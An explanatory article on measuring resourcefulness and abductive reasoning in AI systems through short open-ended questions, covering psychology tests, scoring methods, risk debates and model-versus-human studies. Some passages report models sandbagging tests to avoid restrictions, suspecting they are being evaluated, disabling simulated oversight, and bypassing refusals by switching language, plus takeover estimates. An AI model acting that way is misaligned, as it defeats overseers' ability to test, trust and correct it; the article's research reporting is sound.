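# Testing resourcefulness and abductive reasoning in AI systems with short open-ended questions

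## What the questions ask and what they are meant to reveal

Short open-ended questions are among the easiest tests to give an AI system. The tester types a sentence or two, the system replies in its own words, and somebody judges the reply. Psychologists have put such questions to people since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly to study creativity. Researchers now put them to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, hoping to learn about two abilities in particular. Resourcefulness means finding many possible means to a goal and using them in non-standard ways when the usual ones are missing. Abductive reasoning, or abduction, means inferring a plausible explanation for an observation when the evidence does not settle the matter. Some researchers think both abilities affect how much harm an AI system could do, so the questions appear in AI safety research as well as in psychology.

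### Three sample questions

One example question is "What else could you do with a fork?" A weak answer might list eating salad, eating cake and tossing spaghetti, which are all versions of the same idea. A stronger answer might be to comb out the fringe of a rug, press a pattern into wet clay, lever the lid off a tin of paint, or bend the tines back and screw the handle to a wall as a coat hook. Each of these uses a different property of the fork, such as the even gaps between its tines or the fact that cheap steel bends.

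Psychologists call this the alternative uses task. They use it to measure divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to a question that has no single right answer. The simplest score, fluency, is the number of answers. Originality is a rating, usually from 1 to 5, of how uncommon, clever and far from obvious an answer is. Elaboration is the amount of detail in an answer, which researchers often measure by counting words.

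Suppose you want to roll out dough but have no rolling pin, only a wine bottle, a cheese grater and a tea towel. A weak answer is to buy a rolling pin. A strong one is to soak the label off the bottle, dry it, dust it with flour and roll from the middle of the dough outwards, perhaps after filling the bottle with cold water and corking it for extra weight. The makeshift rolling pin comes from *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 1,683 problems, most of which require using an object in an unconventional way.

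A person can miss the bottle by seeing it only as a thing that holds wine. Psychologists call this tendency to see an object only in its usual role functional fixedness. The classic demonstration is the psychologist Karl Duncker's candle problem. People are given a candle, a book of matches and a box of thumbtacks, and must fix the candle to a wall so that no wax drips on the table below. The neat solution is to tip out the tacks, pin the empty box to the wall and stand the candle in it. This is hard to see for someone who thinks of the box only as a container for the tacks.

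A cook can roll dough with a wine bottle because rolling is one of the bottle's affordances, the actions that an object's physical properties make possible. The bottle is round, smooth, rigid and fairly heavy, and anyone who thinks about those properties instead of the word "bottle" has nearly worked out that it can serve as a rolling pin. Similarly, a key can be used for prying as well as unlocking, and Tian and colleagues list boating, exercise and reaching high places as affordances of a paddle board.

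The dough question is stricter than the fork question because an answer to it can fail. Testers who ask about forks often tell people that their ideas need not be practical, and nobody checks whether a fork would work as a coat hook. Tian and colleagues therefore see their problems as involving divergent thinking, to come up with unusual uses, and convergent thinking, to reach the goal efficiently, and resourcefulness in the full sense requires both.

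The last sample question asks what would explain a street that is wet on one side and dry on the other. "It rained" is a weak answer, since rain alone would have wet both sides. A strong answer includes several possible explanations: a street-cleaning lorry may have driven up one side, the sun may have dried the unshaded half after rain, or a water main may be leaking into one gutter. It also includes a favourite and some idea of what would change that choice. For example, a wet patch that follows the shadow of the buildings would make the sun more likely, while water that is still flowing would make the leak more likely. This is abduction, because all three explanations fit what the observer has seen so far, and choosing between them means going beyond it.

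### Guilford's tests and Peirce's logic

The fork question derives from the work of Joy Paul Guilford (1897–1987), an American psychologist who never believed that intelligence was a single thing. *Joy Paul Guilford* (Comrey, 1993) recounts that he gave intelligence tests to children at a university clinic in Nebraska and noticed how uneven each child's abilities were. During the Second World War, he directed the development of tests for choosing US military pilots, bombardiers and navigators, and his team identified about twenty-five separate mental abilities. He saw that conventional intelligence tests did not measure creativity, and he used his 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association to call for research on it.

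Guilford later arranged mental abilities in a three-dimensional grid. The final version has six operations, five kinds of content and six kinds of product, which makes 180 possible abilities. Divergent and convergent production are separate operations, so in this scheme a talent for listing uses of a fork is distinct from a talent for finding the one right answer. Comrey, a warm admirer of Guilford, counts more than 100 of the 180 as empirically verified but grants that many of them correlate with one another. A single general ability may therefore still underlie them, as the older view held. For much of the two decades after 1950, psychologists studied whether tests of divergent thinking measure anything that intelligence tests do not.

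The street question has an older ancestor. Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher who worked for 32 years as a physical scientist, coined the word "abduction". Before about 1865 logicians had sorted arguments into necessary ones (deduction) and probable ones (induction). Peirce split the probable ones in two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he got there by taking one simple argument and swapping its statements around. With red balls in an urn, the swaps look like this:

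| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | Do the premises guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the balls in this urn are red. This handful came from this urn. | This handful is red. | Yes |
| Induction | This handful is red. This handful came from this urn. | All the balls in this urn are red. | No |
| Abduction | All the balls in this urn are red. This handful is red. | This handful came from this urn. | No |

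The abductive conclusion is an educated guess, since other urns may hold red balls too. The wet street example uses the same reasoning. Street-cleaning lorries wet the side they drive along, and this side is wet, so perhaps a lorry came by.

Induction and abduction are easy to confuse. Both yield conclusions that go beyond the premises, and new information can overturn either, whereas a valid deduction still holds when premises are added. The philosopher Igor Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), distinguishes abduction from induction by its appeal to explanation. Inductive reasoning relies only on observed frequencies. For example, if the street has been wet on nine mornings out of ten, it will probably be wet tomorrow. Abductive reasoning appeals to what would best explain the facts. In Douven's example, two friends, Tim and Harry, fell out badly, and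 someone has just seen them jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up. If we then learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss, that conclusion no longer looks safe, even though the original facts are still true.

In his later work Peirce turned the three inferences into three stages of scientific method. Abduction supplies a hypothesis, deduction derives testable consequences from it, and induction tests them. For example, if a lorry cleaned one side of the street, the litter should be gone from that gutter. If the litter is still there, the investigator returns to abduction for a new hypothesis. A strong answer to the street question already begins the second stage with its remarks about shadows and flowing water.

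### Generating an explanation and selecting one

Peirce used "abduction" for the part of inquiry in which people form hypotheses. Most philosophers now use the word for a later part, in which people judge which hypothesis is best, and they often call this "inference to the best explanation". The two meanings have caused much trouble, some of which goes back to Peirce.

Peirce gave abduction a formula: someone observes a surprising fact, C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. He also held that abduction is the only kind of reasoning that introduces new ideas. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt noticed that these two claims conflict, because the second step already includes A, so the reasoner must have thought of it before applying the formula. Douven recounts this objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on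 Abduction*. Frankfurt then considered whether the formula might instead be a way to decide which hypotheses deserve a test. He rejected that as well, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for any given fact, and the formula would admit them all. Douven doubts this last step because a hypothesis can account for a fact without explaining it satisfactorily. For example, a man with a watering can could have wet half the street, but hardly anyone would accept that as the explanation.

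Tests of abduction can measure two skills: hypothesis generation, which means producing candidate explanations, and hypothesis selection, which means choosing among explanations that the tester supplies. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of research on abduction in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) treat these as successive stages of one process. They find that selection, often in multiple-choice form, is the most common test format. Other researchers ask for free-text explanations and also call this abduction. Salimi and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement about how well models handle abduction to this inconsistent use of the term.

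A selection test also removes a difficulty that real investigators face. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that someone who picks the best of the available explanations may only be picking "the best of a bad lot". This method leads to the truth only if the truth tends to be among the candidates. A multiple-choice test meets that condition by including a good answer in the list, whereas a doctor may consider three diagnoses that are all wrong.

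### Why testers ask open questions, and what it costs

If the street puzzle came with four options (rain, an earthquake, a street-cleaning lorry and a full moon), a system that would never have thought of the lorry could choose it by ruling out the other three. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give this as one of two reasons why the UK AI Security Institute relies more on open questions than on multiple choice. The institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The other reason is that open questions are closer to the way people use chatbots, since users do not normally give a chatbot a set of answers to choose from.

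The institute's questions concern specific risks rather than forks and dough, but the same format works for both. Testers ask a model hundreds of questions, and a typical answer is 100 to 400 words long. Each question has a rubric, which is a set of written scoring instructions that describe a correct, a partially correct and an incorrect answer. The question has to match the rubric, so if the rubric requires two items from a list of five, the question has to ask for two. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe two or three rounds of trial answers and rewriting before a set of questions is final, and they warn against questions that read like an exam. They also try to avoid questions whose answers a model could have memorised. This problem is usually called contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data.

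The institute's sample instructions tell an automated grader to treat the marking guidance as exhaustive and to use nothing from outside it. This keeps marks consistent when a question has a known reference answer (the answer that the test's authors hold to be right). It works badly for improvisation questions such as the fork or the street, because the most inventive reply is quite likely to be one that the test's authors never thought of, and it would score nothing. A rubric for such questions has to describe what makes an answer good, for instance that the uses differ from one another and would physically work, and leave the rest to the grader's judgement.

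Open-ended answers require judgment, whereas a computer can mark a multiple-choice test instantly and without dispute. The institute typically uses graders with PhDs in the relevant discipline, but finds it too slow and expensive to have them mark everything. It gives most of the work to a model judge, a language model that scores another system's answers, after comparing its marks with the experts' on a sample. The experts also make mistakes, so researchers report inter-rater agreement, which is how closely independent raters' scores for the same answers match.

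### What a score can mean

Poor answers can have causes other than a lack of ability. When Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen collected answers from people for comparison, they found that paying a flat fee per answer plus a bonus for correct ones led some participants to type something short and wrong when a question looked too hard, then move on. Models can fall short for other reasons, such as declining to answer, so the institute also calculates the share of correct answers among only the questions a model attempted.

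This rests on the difference between capability, what a system can do, and propensity, what it tends to do when nobody is steering it. The institute's question-and-answer tests are meant to measure capability. Its staff try many prompts and tools to get a model's best performance, because they want to estimate the upper limit. The fork question also mostly tests capability, since it is worded in a way that makes clear unusual uses are welcome. A system that lists thirty of them on request may still stop halfway through a real task when a tool is missing and report that the job is impossible.

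Reliability and validity are properties of the test, not of the system. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, so that an answer gets much the same mark whoever marks it. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen use the word more narrowly, for how often the automated grader agrees with an expert. A test is valid if its score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure and predicts what people use it to predict. Counting the words in each answer would be perfectly reliable but would reveal almost nothing about who could get the dough rolled. Guilford's wartime tests had better evidence of validity. By Comrey's account, selection with those tests cut the failure rate in pilot training to a third of its level at the start of the war.

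## Arguments about which abilities bear most on risk

The idea that resourcefulness and abduction matter for AI risk rests more on argument than on experiment. Its proponents start from premises about what a dangerous act would require of an AI system, and some of those premises are weaker than they seem. The experts who draw up official lists of worrying abilities have mostly included other abilities.

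### Mapping every combination of abilities

The most ambitious proposal is *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. The author, who wrote it in an hour or less, divides the demands of any task into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities. The author argues that knowledge does nothing unless something can process it or act on it, and that physical capabilities can be risky but are fairly easy to control and monitor. Because nearly every dangerous action needs some cognitive processing, the author concludes that cognitive capabilities are the ones to study.

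The author proposes that analysts begin with two lists, one of risks and one of cognitive capabilities. The second would have between 15 and 50 entries, depending on which classification they used. They would then ask which risks each combination of capabilities might enable, leaving aside how much knowledge or equipment would also be needed. They could instead pick a risk and work backwards to the abilities that might enable it, but the author thinks this tempts people to justify what they already believe.

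A list of n capabilities gives 2^n combinations to search, because each capability is either in a combination or out of it, so every new entry doubles the total. Fifteen capabilities give 32,768 combinations, and fifty give about 1.1 × 10^15. At a minute per combination, one analyst could finish the shorter list in about 14 working weeks. The longer list would take more than two billion years, and a computer that judged a million combinations a second would still need about 36 years. These calculations treat each capability as either present or absent. The author also wants warning thresholds, which only make sense if capabilities come in degrees, and with three levels for each capability, even the 15-item list gives about 14 million combinations.

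Analysts could shrink the search by assuming that extra capabilities never make a system safer. If planning and deception together are enough to enable some risk, then every larger combination that contains both would enable it too. On a list of 50 abilities, that finding would settle a quarter of all the combinations for that risk. This assumption may not always hold, since a system that is better at noticing its own errors may well be safer. Analysts could also examine only the 20,875 combinations of three or fewer abilities. But then they would mostly be looking for the smallest set of abilities that suffices for each risk, which is close to the backwards approach that the author wanted to avoid. They would also miss any danger that requires more than three abilities.

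A bigger difficulty is that nobody has data on what a system with strong planning, a weak memory and no grasp of other people's beliefs would do, so each entry in the finished map would be somebody's opinion. The author accepts that the analysis may be intractable and thinks that this would be worth knowing in itself.

The premises also have problems. Knowledge is inert only when the system acts alone. A model can add to the danger just by supplying facts to a person who intends harm and can act on them. Physical capabilities are easy to monitor in a robot arm, but much harder to monitor in an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) with an internet connection and permission to run code. Cognition is a prerequisite for nearly all risks, but harmless tasks require it too. That is a reason to study cognitive abilities in general, but not to focus on resourcefulness or any other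 particular ability.

### Measuring abilities instead of dangerous acts

A more modest argument is that testing the mental abilities behind autonomous action is safer than testing the action itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures autonomy by giving models practical tasks inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. The more closely such a task resembles the behaviour people fear, the more testers learn from it, but the closer they come to producing that behaviour themselves. Short open-ended questions are a good way to test the underlying abilities because answering them, for example by listing uses for a fork, endangers nobody.

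Short open-ended questions may also be harder for a model to identify as safety tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A question about forks gives a model fewer cues that a high score could lead to restrictions than a test of self-replication does. That advantage would disappear if developers began restricting models based on their answers to the fork question.

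The drawback of short open-ended questions is that it takes a longer chain of inference to connect the answers to risk. A model that tries and fails to copy itself to another server has failed at the very thing the testers worry about. A dull list of uses for a fork is evidence about self-replication only if self-replication requires improvisation and the list measures improvisation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an intermediate approach, in which the institute tests "precursors", meaning skills that hazardous capabilities build on, alongside simplified versions of self-replication and AI research.

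One taxonomy for choosing which underlying abilities to test draws on research on animal minds and child development, and on existing tests of language models. It has 24 entries in five families: selfhood, social abilities, physical abilities, reasoning and knowledge, and memory and time. The entries include tool use, deception, long-term planning and reasoning by analogy, but not resourcefulness or abduction. These two may be combinations of other entries, as when a resourceful cook uses tools and plans ahead.

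### The ability to get unstuck

*"Intelligence" → "Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness"*, another LessWrong post, takes the opposite view and treats resourcefulness as central. It suggests that people who fear a takeover by superintelligent AI should stop arguing about what "intelligence" means and name three properties instead. Relentlessness is the ability to keep trying after failing. Resourcefulness is the ability to look for many potential resources and use them in unusual ways in new situations. Creativity is the ability to see a situation in an entirely new way, which suggests whole classes of approach. With dough to roll and no rolling pin, a relentless cook tries a fifth thing after four have failed, a resourceful cook searches the kitchen for anything round and heavy, and a creative cook makes drop scones, which need no rolling.

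Part of the idea comes from Paul Graham, a start-up investor, who wrote that good founders are "relentlessly resourceful". He thought founders need more than persistence because the difficulties in any interesting field are new, and they cannot tell beforehand how hard the next obstacle will be to get through. He thought writers and painters need something else, since their obstacles are mostly internal. The LessWrong author adds creativity to cover those cases.

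The argument for ranking these properties above knowledge is that any hard enough project reaches a point where the known methods run out, and a system that cannot get past such points will stop there. Somebody will eventually build a system that can, so the first one was not the most capable system possible. The author attributes a rough form of this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

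This argument is sound, but it only concerns the most capable systems. A weaker one can do plenty of harm without ever getting stuck, because familiar methods are good enough for a great deal of fraud and many cyberattacks. The argument is therefore a good reason to test for resourcefulness in a system that might outmanoeuvre everyone trying to stop it, but a much weaker reason to do so in a system that helps a criminal follow known methods.

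The author quotes the story of Sable, a fictional AI in the book *If Anyone Builds It*, to show how the danger might arise. Sable's developers train it to keep looking for new approaches to hard problems and not to escape its container. They give it 200,000 graphics processors and some unsolved mathematical problems. It tries one new way of thinking after another, until its thoughts are so unlike those in its training that some of the prohibitions no longer restrain it. The author takes this to mean that the trained persistence generalises further than the trained prohibitions.

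A story cannot establish that empirical claim. The book does offer a real parallel. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse certain requests, and users found that they could get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. This shows that a prohibition can fail to carry over to new circumstances, but not whether persistence carries over any better. Later in the post, the author reconsiders and decides that the real problem is a system that goes after resources nobody has approved. Relentlessness only makes such a system more likely to succeed eventually if the safeguards are imperfect. On that account, the danger lies mainly in what the system tends to do, and resourcefulness adds to it.

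### A test case from mathematics

The author also claims that existing language models hardly rely on this kind of resourcefulness and are "actively bad" at it. On this view, they instead use broad knowledge and match patterns between that knowledge and what the user wants. If so, AI could do valuable intellectual work for people without this dangerous kind of resourcefulness.

A hard test has since come from mathematics. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured a limit of n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. Because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the number of pairs would rise only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1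 + ε) such pairs, where ε is a small positive number that stays fixed as n grows.

Mathematicians had believed for decades that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The model's proof instead uses algebraic number theory, which few people would have expected to help with an elementary question about dots on a page. Arul Shankar, a number theorist quoted in Physics World, took the proof as evidence that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the technical paper has no human co-authors. One person ran the model, two others checked the proof, and a group of mathematicians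 later streamlined it.

Applying number theory to a problem about distances after the standard methods have stalled is a non-standard use of a resource, and it fits the LessWrong author's definition of resourcefulness almost exactly. Language models can therefore no longer be described in general as "actively bad" at resourcefulness. The author's account of how they work may still be right, though, since a system that knew a lot of number theory and was good at making connections might have found the same proof. If so, knowledge and pattern-matching can produce expert-level resourcefulness, and there is less hope of getting the useful work without that resourcefulness.

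An AI system can improvise in mathematics with little risk, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and anyone with the training can check whether a proof works. Agents looked weaker at long practical jobs. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also noted that the length of task an agent can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so their judgement of these weaknesses will have become outdated quickly.

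Several people who commented on the LessWrong post thought the author was wrong about what models lack. One said that relentlessness is trivial to add with a program that keeps telling the model to try again, and that models are already very creative with a little prompting. Another had seen models get stuck in loops, trying ever more hopeless things. These readers agreed that models lacked discernment, the ability to tell which of many attempts deserves more work. This is a reason to use short-question tests to examine which idea a system would pursue, as well as how many it can list.

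In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault reach a view close to the LessWrong author's by a different route. They argue that most people would count reasoning and novel problem-solving as major parts of intelligence. In their view, these abilities help with most tasks and are necessary for many, especially those that could make models transformative or dangerous. They don't think IQ tests can substitute for tests of these abilities, because IQ tests depend heavily on knowledge and speed, in which models already surpass people. OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on one IQ test, which they consider absurd. They tried to make a better test with Starburst, a game in which players work out the physical laws of a fictional universe.

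They say there is a strong case for ranking these abilities first, but they do not explain it. The best argument may be that if models already have more knowledge than any attacker could use, additional knowledge adds little danger, and the risk depends on whatever is still scarce. But once models reason well enough, the main limit may become access to money, laboratories or computers, and a reasoning score would then be a poor measure of how much the danger had grown.

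### Where abduction comes in

An agent that is stuck has to work out why before it can respond well. If its program will not run, a file may be missing, the network may be down, or somebody may have withdrawn the agent's permission to open the file. Each explanation calls for a different response, and in the last case the agent should stop and ask. An agent that is good at workarounds but poor at diagnosis would work on the wrong problem, or treat a deliberate restriction as a technical fault.

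The resourcefulness post describes people making this kind of mistake at workshops. Its author asks players to plan the whole solution to a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before they make a move, although people normally learn the game by trial and error. The few who succeed think through several hypotheses about how each unfamiliar element works. One participant, whose last three ideas had failed, kept wanting to try the next one immediately. After grudgingly coming up with three alternatives to it, this participant solved the level with confidence. These are a teacher's anecdotes, but they show how getting unstuck can depend on generating hypotheses.

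Abduction can also reveal hidden facts about an agent's own situation. Bengio and colleagues reproduce some of o3's written reasoning from a test in which researchers gave it unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete. The reasoning includes the observation that the tasks make no sense and the suggestion that they may be a test. This fits Peirce's formula closely. The tasks are surprising but would be a matter of course in a test, so there is reason to suspect one. A model that can draw such conclusions may behave well only when watched, which would make its safety results less informative. Models may also recognise tests from descriptions of similar ones in their training data, which would rely more on memory than on inference.

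### Official lists and the trouble with creativity

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind try to set out the whole range of abilities that a generally intelligent system would need. They list ten faculties, from perception and memory to problem solving and social cognition, but leave out creativity because they doubt that it can be isolated and measured objectively in AI systems. A creative product is usually defined as both novel and of high quality, but quality is subjective and varies between fields, especially when the product is unlike anything before it. Novelty and quality may also just be general features of intelligent behaviour.

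They propose to measure the processes behind it instead, including world knowledge, problem solving and cognitive flexibility. When they discuss creativity, they describe cognitive flexibility as including the ability to generate a wide variety of distinct ideas, which is what the fork question asks for. But the formal definition in their appendix covers only switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking. By contrast, they list abduction separately under reasoning and define it as involving the generation of new hypotheses.

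Their doubt is about measurement, and a risk can depend on an ability that nobody knows how to test, so the doubt does not show that creativity is unimportant. It does mean that a score on the fork question may largely reflect vocabulary or general knowledge, even if the question's designers meant to test resourcefulness. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how each of the ten faculties in their scheme relates to real-world performance.

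Lists written with risk in mind are more concrete. Bengio and colleagues name seven capabilities that could contribute to a loss of human control over AI: agentic capabilities, deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. They expect that a system would need to combine several of these over long periods in the real world. According to the European Commission, companies can rely on the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) to comply with the AI Act. The chapter requires them to consider four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also lists 14 capabilities that could contribute to such risks, including hacking, persuasion and the automation of AI research.

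Companies' own policies are built in much the same way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve of them and describes thresholds at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Concrete abilities suit such thresholds because a tester can see, for example, whether a model broke into a practice network. A threshold for resourcefulness would be much harder to write.

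General abilities do still appear on the risk lists under other names:

| List | Closest to resourcefulness | Closest to abduction |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues: ten cognitive faculties | Problem solving, which includes overcoming obstacles; cognitive flexibility | Abductive reasoning, by name |
| Bengio and colleagues: seven capabilities relevant to loss of control | Agentic capabilities, which include reaching goals "in spite of obstacles" | Situational awareness; theory of mind, which means inferring people's beliefs and motives |
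| Code of Practice: 14 capabilities that may be sources of risk | Learning new tasks adaptively; using tools | Self-reasoning, which includes knowing whether one is being evaluated |

So the two camps disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Hacking into a well-defended network is likely to involve both improvisation and diagnosis. A test of hacking measures them together with the necessary technical knowledge, and so provides direct evidence about that one danger. A test of the underlying ability might give earlier warning about several dangers at once, including ones nobody has listed, but only if the score predicts what the system can do elsewhere.

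### The same ability in good hands and bad

Resourcefulness is useful nearly everywhere. It helps a repair agent find a substitute for a missing part, and it helps a medical assistant think of a fourth diagnosis after three have failed. For this reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats capabilities as hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. Whether harm follows depends on later events. In Chin's example, the same biological ability can serve medical research or help a malicious person develop a weapon.

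This is awkward for one intended use of the capability map, which was to minimise certain abilities during training. Developers might be able to remove detailed knowledge of a particular pathogen without harming most customers, but removing the ability to cope with surprises would make the product much less useful. A more practical suggestion, from the resourcefulness post, is to train narrow systems to do particular jobs and have another system with little persistence choose among them.

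Bengio and colleagues argue that a loss of control could occur only if an AI system had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A chatbot with no tools may produce an ingenious plan for copying itself to another computer, but it cannot carry out the plan. Bengio and colleagues also describe laboratory cases in which models told to reach a goal at all costs disabled simulated oversight mechanisms.

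The Code of Practice reflects the same division. Besides the capabilities, it lists ten propensities, such as lawlessness and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Another 13 entries cover things such as access to tools and the level of human oversight. The Code calls some of these "affordances", using the word more broadly than when it refers to the possible uses of objects such as forks and bottles.

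Capability, propensity and opportunity are not independent, though. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that growing capability affects all three. More capable systems are better able to cause harm. They are also more likely to become seriously misaligned without anybody noticing, meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. Here the author is most concerned about reasoning that people cannot read, which makes opaque reasoning a rival to resourcefulness as the ability most worth monitoring. Finally, companies will use more capable systems more widely and give them more freedom.

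Because these effects multiply, risk can grow much faster than capability. Doubling each of the three factors would raise their product eightfold. The Redwood author offers guesses for a company that takes no special precautions against hidden misalignment. AI that makes AI research three times faster would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for AI that makes the research ten times faster, and to 25% for AI that fully automates it. The author calls these numbers very uncertain.

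Resourcefulness probably affects risk most directly by giving AI systems more opportunity to cause harm. According to the Redwood author, companies keep them away from high-stakes work mostly because they are not yet capable enough to be worth using there. An agent that can work around a missing tool on its own needs less help, so its owners will tend to give it longer jobs and wider permissions, and to check on it less often.

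## Comparisons of models and people on unusual uses of objects

The alternative uses task is the most widely used test of divergent thinking, so researchers tried it on chatbots soon after ChatGPT became popular. Models now beat the average person on most versions of the task. How much that means depends on details such as how much time people had, how many words the models could use, and whether workability counted towards the score.

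### How testers run and score the task

People usually take the test online. They read the instructions, see the name of an object and type uses for it until the time runs out. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) allowed 30 seconds for each of four objects: a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. They asked for ideas that people would find clever, unusual or humorous, allowed silly and impractical ones, and told participants to put quality ahead of quantity. Other researchers allow two or three minutes per object.

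Models get nearly the same instructions as people but no time limit, since they write much faster. In trial runs, the older version of ChatGPT always gave ideas in tens, whereas people typically gave three. People's ideas were mostly one to three words long ("cat playhouse" for the box). Koivisto and Grassini therefore told each chatbot how many ideas to give, from one to six, and limited each idea to three words. They also opened a new session for each run so that the chatbot had no access to its earlier answers.

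Besides fluency, originality and elaboration, the task has a fourth traditional measure, flexibility, which is the number of different kinds of use in a list. Suppose somebody gives five uses for a fork, and a rater scores them like this:

| Answer | Kind of use | Originality (1 to 5) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair comb | Combing | 2 | 2 |
| Comb for a doll's wig | Combing | 2 | 5 |
| Mark out even seed rows in a tray of compost | Marking | 4 | 10 |
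| Catapult for peas | Launching | 3 | 3 |
| Eating cake | Ordinary use | not scored | not scored |

Fluency is 4, because eating cake is an ordinary use of a fork and doesn't count. Flexibility is 3, since two of the answers use the fork as a comb. Elaboration is 5 words per answer. Originality is 2.75 on average, or 4 if only the best answer counts. A stricter scorer might include the cake answer and give it a 1 for originality, which would lower the average to 2.4.

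Results depend on whether a list of ideas is scored by its average or its best answer. In Koivisto and Grassini's data, each extra idea lowered a list's average rating by about 0.09 and raised its best rating by about 0.14. People who list more ideas produce more weak ones but also have more chances at a good one. Comparing ten ideas from a model with three from a person therefore unfairly favors the person if the average is scored and the model if the best answer is scored.

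Flexibility can also describe the order in which ideas come. In *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024) used software to sort answers into categories by meaning, then looked for jumps between categories. The fork list has two jumps, from combing to marking and from marking to launching. Some people searched a few categories deeply and others jumped between many, but both groups were about equally creative. The more flexible models scored higher on creativity.

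### The chatbots' early wins

Koivisto and Grassini compared 256 people with three chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a writing tool called Copy.ai. Each chatbot took the test 11 times. Six raters, who did not know that any of the answers came from AI, gave the chatbots an average of 2.91 out of 5 and the people 2.47. The best answer for each object averaged 3.61 for the chatbots and 3.18 for the people. The raters scored GPT-4 particularly highly. For the box, it suggested a "cat amusement park", which they preferred to the cat playhouse.

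Part of the difference came from very low scores among people. In 7% of trials, a person's best answer scored below 2, but no chatbot's best answer ever did. The raters gave a 1 to ordinary uses, nonsensical answers and missing answers, so some of these low scores may come from people who ran out of time.

The paper's title refers to the highest scores. Koivisto and Grassini scored the best answers for four objects in two ways, by human ratings and by a computer's estimate of how far each answer's meaning was from the object. This gave eight comparisons, and a person had the highest score in six of them. But there were 256 people and only 33 chatbot sessions, so people had many more chances to get the highest score. When the human ratings of the best answers are averaged over all four objects, the top chatbot session scored 4.63 and the top person 4.25. The study therefore gives stronger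 evidence that some people's single answers beat the chatbots' than that some people were reliably better.

In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) gave 50 people the original test, with 30 seconds per object, and another 50 a version with two minutes per object and a reminder that quality and quantity both mattered. The chatbots' average answers were better in both versions, but people's best answers were about as good as the chatbots' best only in the longer one. Because the time and the wording changed together, it is unclear which change helped. The raters agreed poorly with one another, but the computer's estimates showed the same pattern.

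Another study, from 2024, compared GPT-4 with 151 people, who had three minutes per object to list uses for a fork and a rope. For each person, the researchers ran a separate GPT-4 session and asked for the same number of uses that person had given, about seven on average. An automatic scorer rated GPT-4's answers as more original for both objects. GPT-4's answers were also much longer, at about 15 words against 3.

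Answer length may account for some of that lead. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, scored originality with the same underlying language data. When their prompt asked models for short sentences or phrases, the models scored 0.744 and people 0.696. They then reworded the prompt only to ask for fewer words, which made the models' answers about as short as people's. The models' score fell to 0.711, which removed more than two thirds of their lead.

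### Fourteen models, and thirteen tasks

In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) examined whether newer models did better than older ones. They asked 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, for up to 100 uses per object and ranked their automatic originality scores against those of the same 151 people. Every model scored above the average person. GPT-4o ranked highest, at about the 78th percentile, and Gemini Pro lowest, at about the 66th.

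Haase and colleagues found no evidence that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months, but their data are compatible with considerable progress as well as with none. GPT-4 had averaged 3.22 on five objects in March 2023, and the new average was 3.67. This rise of 0.45 is about as large as the gap between chatbots and people in Koivisto and Grassini's ratings. It narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), which can easily happen with so few objects.

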